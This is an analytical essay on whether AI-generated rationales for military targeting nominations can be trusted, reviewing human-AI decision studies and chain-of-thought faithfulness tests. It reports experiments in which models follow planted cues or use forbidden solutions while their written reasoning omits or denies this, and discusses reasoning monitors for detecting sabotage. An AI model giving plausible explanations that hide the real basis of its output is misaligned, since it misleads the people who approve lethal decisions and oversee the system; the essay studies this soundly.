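Fok and Weld give the case of an AI that is right only 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, so even a very inaccurate AI helps a little. Someone who always defers to an AI because of its good record is right exactly as often as the AI. A person can improve on that by learning when the AI fails, as photographers do when they override automatic exposure in snow. This is close to what Wood expects of a handler.

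#### What the experiments found

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 study-task combinations. In 21 of them, explanations did not produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together outperform either alone. People in these experiments predicted whether defendants would reoffend, picked out fake reviews or chose treatments for sepsis. Five combinations did show complementary performance, and Fok and Weld judge that in all five the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. The tasks were trivia questions, questions answerable from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could converse with the model. The remaining three are unclear, because people also achieved complementary performance when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence score.

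The pattern may be less clear than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when they already knew the results, and some of the decisions were not obvious. For example, they count written rationales for questions about long documents as unverifiable in one study, but interactive ones for a similar task as verifiable in another. Also, 17 of the 21 failures used feature importance, which lists or highlights the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most. The table is therefore better evidence against that format than against reasons in prose.

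A direct experiment supports the theory more firmly. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 340 people which of four exits was the true way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only the suggestion, and the rest also saw the route to that exit highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

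On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no notable difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it made them accept fewer. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account is that people check an explanation when that is much easier than doing the task themselves, and otherwise may go along with the AI. Their later experiments fit this account. Explanations did more to stop people accepting wrong suggestions when they were easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned more money.

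The high stakes in targeting should encourage approvers to check explanations, but they have little time. A written list of turns through the maze is harder to check than a highlighted line, and a paragraph about trucks and telephone calls is more like the list. An approver who has 20 seconds and would need to open three databases to check the paragraph probably won't do it.

Fluent text can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged factual claims. Those who read a language model's explanation worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Giving people both the explanation and the search results was no better than giving them the search results alone. Similarly,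 people who see a confident summary next to the imagery might judge no better than those who see only the imagery.

#### When an unfaithful rationale is good enough

Fok and Weld argue that an unfaithful rationale can still be useful. They note that people often reach an answer by quick intuition and then build a slower argument for it. The argument misdescribes how they found the answer, but it is useful if other people can check it. Suppose the munitions had never left the building, and the model relied on the old label but pointed the approver to a recent photograph of men unloading shells. The photograph would be a good reason to believe that munitions are there, even though it had no influence on the recommendation.

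Confirming the trucks and the intercepted call would not be enough for Fok and Weld, however, because they ask for verification of the answer, not just of each statement. In their example, software predicts that a film review is positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are in the text, but they don't show the reviewer's overall opinion.

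The most serious problem for this view is that the model selects the evidence, and nothing on the screen shows what it left out. The maze experiments avoided this problem because every wrong suggestion came with a route that visibly crossed a wall, but in an intelligence file, a wrong conclusion can be based entirely on true statements.

Fok and Weld suggest an answer using another maze, where the question is which of three exits is nearest. A route to one exit doesn't tell the person much, since another exit might be nearer, but the shortest routes to all three would settle the question. They offer this as a conjecture and did not run the experiment. They also mention evaluative AI, a proposal in which software presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one.

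In the munitions store example, the screen would show how well the evidence fits a munitions store and how well it fits an ordinary warehouse. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Night-time trucks and a question about the next delivery are just as likely at a grocery wholesaler, so the approver would see that they give almost no reason to prefer the munitions explanation.

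The comparison takes more time and effort, as Fok and Weld acknowledge of such methods generally. It is also limited by the list of alternatives. If the same model writes both sides, it can leave facts out of both, so it would be safer to have another analyst or a separate search look for the innocent explanation.

Fok and Weld limit their claim to a single isolated decision. They accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time, and that engineers can use them to find faults. An approver who reads hundreds of nominations from the same model is not making isolated decisions, so faithfulness may matter more to that approver than "largely irrelevant" suggests.

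### Acceptance

An approver can also trust the software too little and so reject its advice when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), who teaches law at the University of Haifa, complains that legal and ethical writers keep assuming that people will rubber-stamp targeting recommendations. He says they overlook research in which people hesitate to rely on machines when the risks are high. He doesn't call for persuasive explanations. But if he is right, an explanation that people understand might improve decisions by reducing this hesitation, even if the explanation is not faithful.

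Aversion can do harm because a person who ignores the software must still decide somehow, perhaps by relying on a tired analyst's guess. The argument is most appealing when the software advises against a strike. If it warns that a building is probably full of civilians and the commander dismisses the warning because it came from a machine, people may die needlessly. An explanation in familiar terms could lead the commander to consider the warning.

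There is also a simple statistical case for acceptance. Suppose the approver follows the AI in a share *r* of cases, whether or not the AI is right in them, and otherwise relies on his or her own judgement. The accuracy of the decisions is then

r × a + (1 − r) × h

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 85% to 89%. Raising *r* improves accuracy whenever *a* is greater than *h*, even without checking or faithfulness. Fok and Weld accept this point when the rules require a person to decide but the AI performs better, since explanations tend to make people trust the recommendation. But they doubt that a person who trusts it blindly provides meaningful oversight.

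Some military evidence suggests the same. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports that explanatory features reduced aversion among Israeli military personnel. However, Samotin (2026) cautions that evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI remains limited.

#### More trust in wrong advice

An explanation that makes people accept good advice may make them accept bad advice too. Bansal, Wu and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with about 100 people in each condition. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the test questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence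 score, and other groups also saw an explanation.

The explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with an explanation of the recommended answer added. These averages don't show that, on both the beer reviews and the law questions, this explanation tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong.

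Probasco and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that unfaithful explanations increase acceptance of wrong recommendations. But it did not compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones, so it cannot show that unfaithfulness was the cause. The law questions do come close to the case Probasco and colleagues have in mind. The experimenters could not get software to generate reasonable explanations for these questions, so they adapted some from a preparation book and wrote the others themselves. These explanations can't describe the AI's computation. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent human argument for it, much as the approver reads a competent argument about trucks.

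The statistical case has another weakness in targeting, because accuracy counts wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections equally. Deaths from a strike on a grocery warehouse can't be undone, while a munitions store wrongly rejected as a target will often still be there the next day. Accuracy could therefore rise from 85% to 89% while serious harm increased, if the remaining errors included more wrongful approvals. The same difference in harm favours accepting advice not to strike, which is one reason to treat warnings and nominations differently.

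#### Acceptance only when the AI is confident

Supporters of the acceptance view can try to raise trust selectively. Bansal and colleagues designed an "adaptive" explanation that included only the case for the recommended answer when the AI's confidence was high, and added the case for the second most likely answer when it was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, as intended.

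But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. One likely reason is that people who became suspicious still had to find the right answer themselves. A suspicious target approver, by contrast, can reject the nomination or send it back for more work without knowing what the building is.

The method depends on the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people found it hard to spot mistakes the AI made with high confidence, and the munitions store could easily be one of those mistakes. A model that treats a database label as decisive might nominate the grocery warehouse with high confidence, and the screen would then show no counter-argument. Tests therefore have to show that high confidence deserves trust before anyone designs a screen to encourage that trust.

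### What each view would put on the approver's screen

An approver's screen could combine all of this by stating which entry determined the nomination, linking to the evidence and giving the system's record in similar cases. But someone with very little time will read only the first line or two, so designers would still have to choose what goes there. The table covers both versions of the munitions-store example and compares the three alternatives with the faithfulness requirement that Sullivan's argument for the Lieber Institute supports.

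| View | What the screen would have to show | If the building holds groceries | If the munitions are still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | The database label determined the nomination | The approver knows which entry to check, and finds the error if he or she looks at its date | The approver may hesitate over an old entry and ask for confirmation |
| Tested reliability | How often the model has been right about munitions stores in this theatre, with a separate figure for files that contain old entries | A poor figure for old entries prompts a trained handler to hold the nomination, provided that somebody tested for it | The same poor figure delays a correct nomination |
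| Checkable evidence | Links to the dated label, the imagery and the transcript, set against the best case for an ordinary warehouse | The approver sees that the trucks and the call fit a wholesaler equally well | The approver needs something more specific, such as a recent photograph of munitions, before approving |
| Acceptance | A short, understandable case for the nomination, with a counter-argument when the model's confidence is low | The approver is more likely to approve a mistaken strike, unless low confidence brings up the counter-argument | The approver is less likely to reject a correct nomination out of distrust |

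## Can faithfulness be measured?

A screen that shows the database label as the reason for a nomination helps only if the label really was the reason. There is no true account of what the model did, so the rationale cannot be checked against one.

### Why there is no answer key

Engineers who hold a model's files can record every number it computes on the way to an output. But the record is enormous, and nothing in it labels which numbers show that the model relied on, for example, a database entry. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, consider it impossible to establish complete faithfulness, because that would mean reverse-engineering a mechanism with several billion parameters. People can't supply a correct explanation for comparison either. An imagery analyst can list good reasons to think that a building holds munitions, but can't know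 which of them influenced the model's output.

Researchers can sometimes see part of a model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used features that work like a lookup table (something near 36 plus something near 60) alongside features that calculate. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. A file on a building is far longer than a sum, and a model's computation over it is much harder to trace in this way.

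Researchers can also check tests of faithfulness against rationales whose faithfulness is already known. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers edited models to produce pairs of rationales, one known to be faithful and the other unfaithful, and then checked which tests ranked the faithful one higher. Passing this check shows only that a test works on edited models.

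Researchers therefore test narrower questions that experiments can answer. Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four requirements, which help show what each test covers. The steps in the rationale must matter to the conclusion (causal relevance), and the conclusion must depend on those steps and not on some hidden cause (causal dependence). The rationale must disclose every critical cause (completeness), and its reasoning must meet the standards of the subject (soundness). They are less strict about soundness, since a model can accurately report bad reasoning.

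### Planting a cue

The most common test is a counterfactual test with a planted cue. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the score for each switched case as

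F = 1 if the reasoning contains the meaning of the cue, and F = 0 if it does not

The average of F is the acknowledgement rate. Cases in which the model keeps its original answer don't enter it.

Turpin and colleagues used a subtler cue in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They ordered the options so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the position, even when it argued in detail for a wrong answer. A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, cautiously concludes that the question must affect the answer at least partly by some route other than the written reasoning.

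Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the test with the same six kinds of cue on thirty models. All thirty followed the cues at least sometimes, although Anthropic had written in the documents it publishes with new models that those models hardly use such cues any more. The models acknowledged a cue more often when it pointed to a wrong answer than when it pointed to the right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of the gap arose because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second attempt without using the cue. After Redwood dropped questions where this had happened, a gap of 19 points remained.

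The replication could not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures. Part of the reason may be the judge, the language model that classifies whether each piece of reasoning acknowledges the cue. Measured faithfulness was much lower with Claude 3 Opus as the judge than with Claude Opus 4.8 on the same transcripts, and without correct labels nobody can tell which judge was right. An automated system ran the experiments, and the researcher in charge was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

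In these experiments the cue is usually in the user's message, whereas a targeting model would more likely find the old label in a file that other software fetched for it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the cue's location matters on 15 open-weight models. Their cues revealed a user's preferences, such as whether a county board should resettle Afghan refugees. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, and either summarised the preference or left the model to infer it from raw emails and notes.

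They also set a stricter standard than a mention, requiring the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models met this standard less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tool output ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. A second judge model only partly agreed with the first on individual transcripts but found the same pattern.

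This is worrying for targeting, although the comparison isn't exact. A model perhaps shouldn't tailor its answers to a user's politics, but a database entry is legitimate evidence, and there is no obvious reason for the model's explanation to omit it.

### What a 25% rate says about one rationale

Suppose engineers take 200 invented building files and add an old "munitions store" label to each. The label changes 60 of the model's answers, and 15 of the rationales for those 60 answers mention it. The acknowledgement rate is 15/60, or 25%.

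Gema and colleagues also measure how often an answer follows the cue silently, as a share of all cases. It is the share of answers that follow the cue, multiplied by the share of those that don't acknowledge it:

(60/200) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.225

So in 45 of the 200 files, the label changed the answer without appearing in the rationale. That figure is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the system, but an approver with a single rationale still doesn't know whether the label changed the answer in that case.

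The rate ignores the 140 files where the label changed nothing, but they matter here. Such cases are also common in real experiments. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67–76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue in those cases too. Suppose that 35 of the 140 rationales mention the label.

| | Rationale mentions the label | Rationale doesn't mention it | Total |
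|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed the answer | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Label didn't change the answer | 35 | 105 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The label changed the answer in 15 of the 50 cases where the rationale mentions it and in 45 of the 150 where it doesn't, which is 30% of each group. With these numbers, a mention of the label gives no information about whether the label changed the answer. If none of the 140 rationales for unchanged answers had mentioned the label, every mention would have marked an answer that the label changed. The acknowledgement rate is 25% in both scenarios, because 15 of the 60 rationales for changed answers mention the label.

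Errors by the judge further weaken individual verdicts. Zaman and Srivastava found that only 36% of the rationales their judge model flagged as mentioning the cue actually did, and that it flagged only 31% of those that did. If a judge with those error rates had produced the count of 15, only about 5 of the 15 would be real mentions, and the other 45 rationales would include about 12 more. The corrected rate would be 17 out of 60, or about 29%. That is close to the uncorrected 25%, even though most of the judge's positive verdicts would be wrong.

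Engineers could instead rerun the model on the one file without the label, as investigators might after a strike. They would need several runs, since the model selects its words partly by chance. This would show how the label affected the model's output for that file, which an average across files can't show. But the test only detects influences that someone thought to remove, so a rationale that passes may still omit another influence.

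### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues changed the model's reasoning instead of its input. Sun and colleagues describe four versions of this test. The tester can stop the reasoning early and ask for an answer, insert a mistake into one step and let the model continue, or replace the whole text with meaningless symbols such as dots. In these three versions, the answer should change if it depends on the reasoning. In the fourth, the tester rewords the first part of the reasoning without altering its meaning, and the answer should stay the same.

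Lanham and colleagues counted how often the answer changed, while later researchers measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. Suppose the model gives "munitions store" a probability of 0.90 after its full reasoning about the trucks and the call. If it already gives 0.88 after the first sentence, the score is 0.02 and the rest of the text hardly mattered. If it gives only 0.40 at that point, the score is 0.50.

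A high score shows that the answer depended on the text, but the old label may have shaped the text. A low score may mean that the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, or that the model worked out the same steps internally and wrote them down accurately without needing to. Models can also write a mistake and then not use it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without comment. The method also can't test a justification that the model writes after its answer.

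Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, extend the idea by measuring how strongly the model has settled on an answer after every step. They check this measure against a counterfactual test, which labels a case a shortcut if the model gets it right with a cue and wrong without it. In shortcut cases, confidence tended to be high from the start. When the cue was an explicit hint, the measure scored 0.78 on mathematics and 0.64 on code for one small model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They kept only challenging mathematics questions, but a model might also be confident early because a case is easy, so the measure could wrongly flag a recommendation about an obvious munitions depot as a shortcut.

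Another variant changes the model instead of the text. Engineers train the model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then check whether it still gives the same answer. This takes into account what the model learned in training, but Sun and colleagues note that it can only test knowledge that appears in the reasoning, so it misses any influence left out of the written steps.

### Activation patching

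Yeo and colleagues look inside the model with a technique called activation patching. It needs three kinds of run. In a clean run, the model reads the original input. In a corrupted run, it reads an input with a few words replaced so that the answer should change, for instance with "grocery store" in place of "munitions store" on the label. In a patched run, it reads the corrupted input again, but the researchers copy in the internal values that the clean run produced for one token at one layer of the network. If the original answer becomes likelier again, that location carried some of the influence:

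indirect effect = p(patched) − p(corrupted)

If the probability of "munitions store" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.6 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5. The researchers repeat this for every layer and for every token from the first replaced word onwards. They build one grid of effects for the answer, Cₐ, and another for the explanation, Cₑ. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two grids. It is 1 if the grids have the same pattern and can't go below −1.

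As a simplified example, suppose a single number measures the effect of each of the label, the trucks and the call, and their effects on the answer are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If their effects on the explanation are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the explanation scores 0.99. If they are (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), it scores 0.39. The score is therefore higher when the explanation depends on the same parts of the input as the answer does.

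However, it does not check what the explanation says. The label could lead the model both to nominate the building and to write a paragraph about trucks. The two grids would then match well, and the paragraph would score highly without mentioning the label, an omission that a counterfactual test would catch.

Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, each with and without extra training to follow instructions. The versions with this training generally scored higher. On one set of commonsense questions, for example, the middle-sized model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.39.

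They also found a positive correlation between faithfulness and plausibility on both tasks where they compared the two. If this held generally, a convincing rationale would be some evidence of a faithful one, and much of the worry about the trucks and the call would be misplaced. But each correlation is based on six models, and Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small. Larger models and those with the extra training also tended to do better on both scores, which doesn't show that the more convincing of two rationales from the same model is the more faithful one.

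GPT-4o, rather than people, judged plausibility on six questions. One was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making. That is a question about faithfulness, so the plausibility and faithfulness scores were not quite separate.

Plausibility and faithfulness can diverge in individual cases. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model explains whether elderly donors' kidneys are suitable for young recipients, and the explanation scores 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness. This plausibility score includes agreement with an expert's explanation, so it differs from the plausibility that GPT-4o rated. One example can't overturn a correlation, but an approver also has only one case to judge, and its explanation may be plausible without being faithful.

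### Predicting the model on changed inputs

If a rationale describes what drives a model, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do with a slightly different file. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this. A model answers a question and explains itself. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and has to guess how the first will answer a similar question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

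(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictors. Most questions described a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement. The second question in each pair came from the same real dataset and differed from the first in at most two details. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores between 11% and 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain information about the model itself, and don't help merely because they are sensible readings of the case.

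However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The munitions rationale would probably mislead in the same way. Anyone who believed it would expect the model to drop the nomination if the trucks were removed from the file, but the model would keep it.

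*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a much less favourable result for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The explanations of two untrained base models did not help the five predictors. After further training, the models' explanations helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims, often wrong, about what would change the answer. I expect results in targeting to be closer to this one than to the favourable one, because an intelligence file looks more like an open-ended prompt than a table of patient details, and mistakes are the cases an approver most needs to foresee.

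Prediction may also measure an explanation's usefulness rather than its faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used both people and models as predictors, treats successful prediction as a sign that an explanation is useful. A rationale could be useful because it accurately describes one of the model's habits, even if that habit did not affect the recommendation being explained.

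### Whether leaving out a cue is unfaithful

Most of the evidence that models explain themselves unfaithfully comes from experiments with planted cues, and Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have concluded too much from it. They argue that any readable explanation loses information, so a rationale that omits a cue may be incomplete without being false.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result. On three small models, the planted-cue test classed at least 80% of the switched cases as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in the same cases with dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of the cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected some of the answers. They also asked each question many times. With the professor cue, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts.

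The repeated attempts are weaker evidence than they look. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of mentioning the cue, eight attempts give a 90% chance of at least one mention. Zaman and Srivastava reply that this rise didn't occur with other cues, which suggests that the type of cue matters, not just the number of attempts. Still, an approver reads only one rationale, not the best of 16.

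Their most interesting experiment separates two routes from the cue to the answer. The direct effect is the change in probability when they add the cue but keep the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the change when they leave out the cue but use the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present. Suppose the probability of "munitions store" is 0.20 without the label. Adding the label raises it to 0.50, a direct effect of 0.30. Removing the label and inserting the paragraph about the trucks and the call gives 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.25. In that case the paragraph helps produce the answer as well as justify it. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects like this for the professor cue in all three small models, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

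They are right that an omission doesn't prove the written reasoning irrelevant. But their results are least reassuring for the cue most like a database label, a metadata tag containing the answer. With this cue, the direct effect generally dominated in the small models, and repeated attempts hardly increased the number of mentions. They think this kind of cue encourages the model to justify an answer it already has.

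METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a different defence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It asks whether a model's reasoning contains enough to reveal what the model is doing. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, and varied how hard the clues were to decipher. The answers were numbers, because a model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice test.

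A strict definition of faithfulness requires the model to acknowledge the clue, which the models did not do reliably. A relaxed definition requires only that the reasoning show every major step from the clue to the answer. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, and found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed definition. It also had a model read the reasoning and judge whether the original model had used a clue. This detector correctly classified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without one.

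METR's defence is strong for elaborate reasoning, such as planning sabotage, which is METR's main worry. But a model can read the label "munitions store" and use it without working anything out. The three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were all this simple, and the strict faithfulness scores for them were often low. The detector still caught about 99% of the simplest clues, but it was looking for signs that a model hadn't really solved a difficult problem. A paragraph about night-time trucks reads much the same whether or not the trucks influenced the model.

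Barez and colleagues accept that planted-cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they regard any notable amount of it as dangerous. In their view, an explanation that omits a shortcut the model took in arithmetic is lossy but may still be useful once someone has checked it. They call an explanation actively misleading if a cue drove the answer and the reasoning gives other grounds.

For a strike, that distinction settles most of the dispute. A rationale that leaves out the label omits the one item that decided the nomination, and calling the rationale incomplete does not make it safer to act on.

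### Agreement between the tests, and what each one needs

If all these tests measured the same property, a model that improved on one should improve on the others. Sun and colleagues trained three small models to produce reasoning that scored well on one test, then scored them on the others. Among the four tests that cut or corrupt the reasoning, the gains carried over in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, where chance would give about 36 in each case. Training on the test that makes a model forget a step worked better, improving the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons. The tests seem to be related, but a high score on one is poor evidence of a high score on another.

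Tests that look similar can disagree just as badly. Yeo and colleagues compared activation patching with another method. Both compare what influences the answer with what influences the explanation, but the other method calculates the influence of input words differently. On commonsense questions, its score fell from 0.89 for the middle-sized instruction-trained Gemma model to 0.15 for the largest, while the patching score went from 0.39 to 0.37. Jingyi Sun, who led the training study, writes in her thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), that no single metric is likely to be enough for every task. A contract that requires a "faithful" model without specifying how to test it would therefore let the supplier choose the test that gives its model the highest score.

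| Test | What the tester counts | Access needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | Rationales that mention the cue, among the answers it changed | Permission to run the model and read its reasoning | At least two runs per case, plus a judge |
| Cut or corrupted reasoning | Changes in the answer or in its probability | Control over the reasoning text, and output probabilities for a graded score | At least one extra run for each change |
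| Confidence after each step | How early the model settles on an answer | Output probabilities | 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per case on small models |
| Forgetting a step | Whether the answer changes | The model's weights, and the means to retrain it | A round of training for each step |
| Activation patching | Similarity between influences on the answer and on the explanation | The model's internal values | One run for each token at each layer |
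| Prediction on changed inputs | Extra correct predictions made with the explanation | Inputs, answers and explanations only | Many cases and several predictors |

The times for the confidence test come from Zhang and colleagues, who also timed two alternatives. A model that read the reasoning took about 0.2 seconds per case, and a method that repeatedly sampled answers took around 4 seconds. A targeting model would probably be much larger and slower. Patching takes far more computation than any of these, since a 1,000-token file and a 40-layer model would need up to 40,000 runs for one nomination. The prediction test needs the least access to the model, but it measures a model's performance over many cases and can't show that a particular rationale is faithful.

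Access is getting harder for outside testers. According to the Redwood Research replication, the newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested show only a summary of their reasoning. Outside testers can't cut or corrupt text that the developer withholds, and the summary might leave out a mention of the label that was in the full reasoning. An armed force that buys such a model would have to negotiate access to the full reasoning and the internal values, or rely on the developer to run those tests and report the results.

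## Does preference training favour convincing explanations?

An armed force that can't run these tests can still ask how the developer trained the model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude go through preference training, which makes a model more likely to give responses that people, or a model used in their place, rate higher. The raters see the response but not the computation behind it, so this training can be expected to make rationales more plausible, whether or not it makes them more faithful.

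### What the reward depends on

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes preference training in three stages. First, annotators, typically crowdworkers, judge a model's responses, often by choosing the better of two. Developers then train a reward model to predict such judgements, because they can't get people to rate every response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

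Annotators often disagree. Lodoen and Orchard give agreement rates of 76% among OpenAI's annotators for GPT-3 and 63% among Anthropic's. A reward model therefore predicts a probability, commonly with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Here x is the prompt, which for a targeting model includes the file on the building, and r(x, A) is the score for response A. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1.5 gives 82%. Developers fit the reward model so that its scores make the annotators' recorded choices as likely as possible.

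The score depends only on the prompt and the text. Suppose two models read the file on the grocery wholesaler and write the same paragraph about the trucks and the intercepted call. One nominated the building because of the trucks, and the other because of the old database label. Both paragraphs get the same score, so training can't favour the model whose paragraph is faithful.

Suppose a model that relied on the label writes two rationales. The paragraph about the trucks and the call scores 2.0, because annotators like reasons that read like analysis. A sentence saying that the database lists the building as a munitions store scores 0.5. The formula gives the paragraph an 82% chance of being preferred, so training makes the model more likely to write it.

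Annotators would give the same scores if the trucks really had been the reason for the nomination, and training would then favour the faithful rationale. Preference training therefore favours the explanations annotators like, whether or not they are faithful. It does harm when annotators dislike the model's real reason.

The model could also get the higher score with a faithful explanation, by learning to rely on the trucks. But the label may predict the right answer more often than the trucks do. In that case, rewarding right answers keeps the model relying on the label, while rewarding good reasons teaches it to cite the trucks in its explanations.

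### A solution the model must not use

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, created this conflict on purpose. In a setting they call Math Book, a model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt also contains a "book" with three problems and the solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to answer. An instruction reads "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

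In the other setting, BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. One sentence is about a client who heard a good review of a toolmaker's service. The model is instructed not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs.

Ferreira and colleagues ran a counterfactual test to find out whether the model used the forbidden information anyway. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, and the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Another language model judged whether each response admitted using the forbidden information.

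The researchers also tested a reward model on its own. For each of 200 problems, a larger language model wrote a wrong response, a correct one that admitted using the solutions, and a correct one that didn't. The reward model scored both kinds of correct response above the wrong ones, but it scored those that admitted breaking the instruction lower than those that didn't. When the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt, admitting the use of the solutions no longer lowered the score.

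#### Choosing the best of 16 responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-16 selection. The language model writes 16 responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged but can greatly change what people read. Suppose a quarter of a model's rationales for a nomination cited the trucks, and the reward model always scored those highest. Selection would raise the chance that the approver saw one of them from 25% to 99%.

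Ferreira and colleagues applied this selection to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: right answers with the solution in the prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: right answers without it | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: responses that admit using the solutions | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answers with the profession in the prompt | 56.7% | 72.4% |
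| BiasQA: stereotyped answers without it | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: responses that admit relying on a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Accuracy on Math Book rose by 18 points with the solution and by 22 points without it, so the reward model was mostly selecting better mathematics. Having the solution still added 15.0 points, down from 18.8, yet fewer than one in fifty responses included an admission of using it. That rate had fallen, but the drop was small enough to be variation between runs. With a smaller Llama model, the advantage from the solution grew from 11.8 to 17.5 points.

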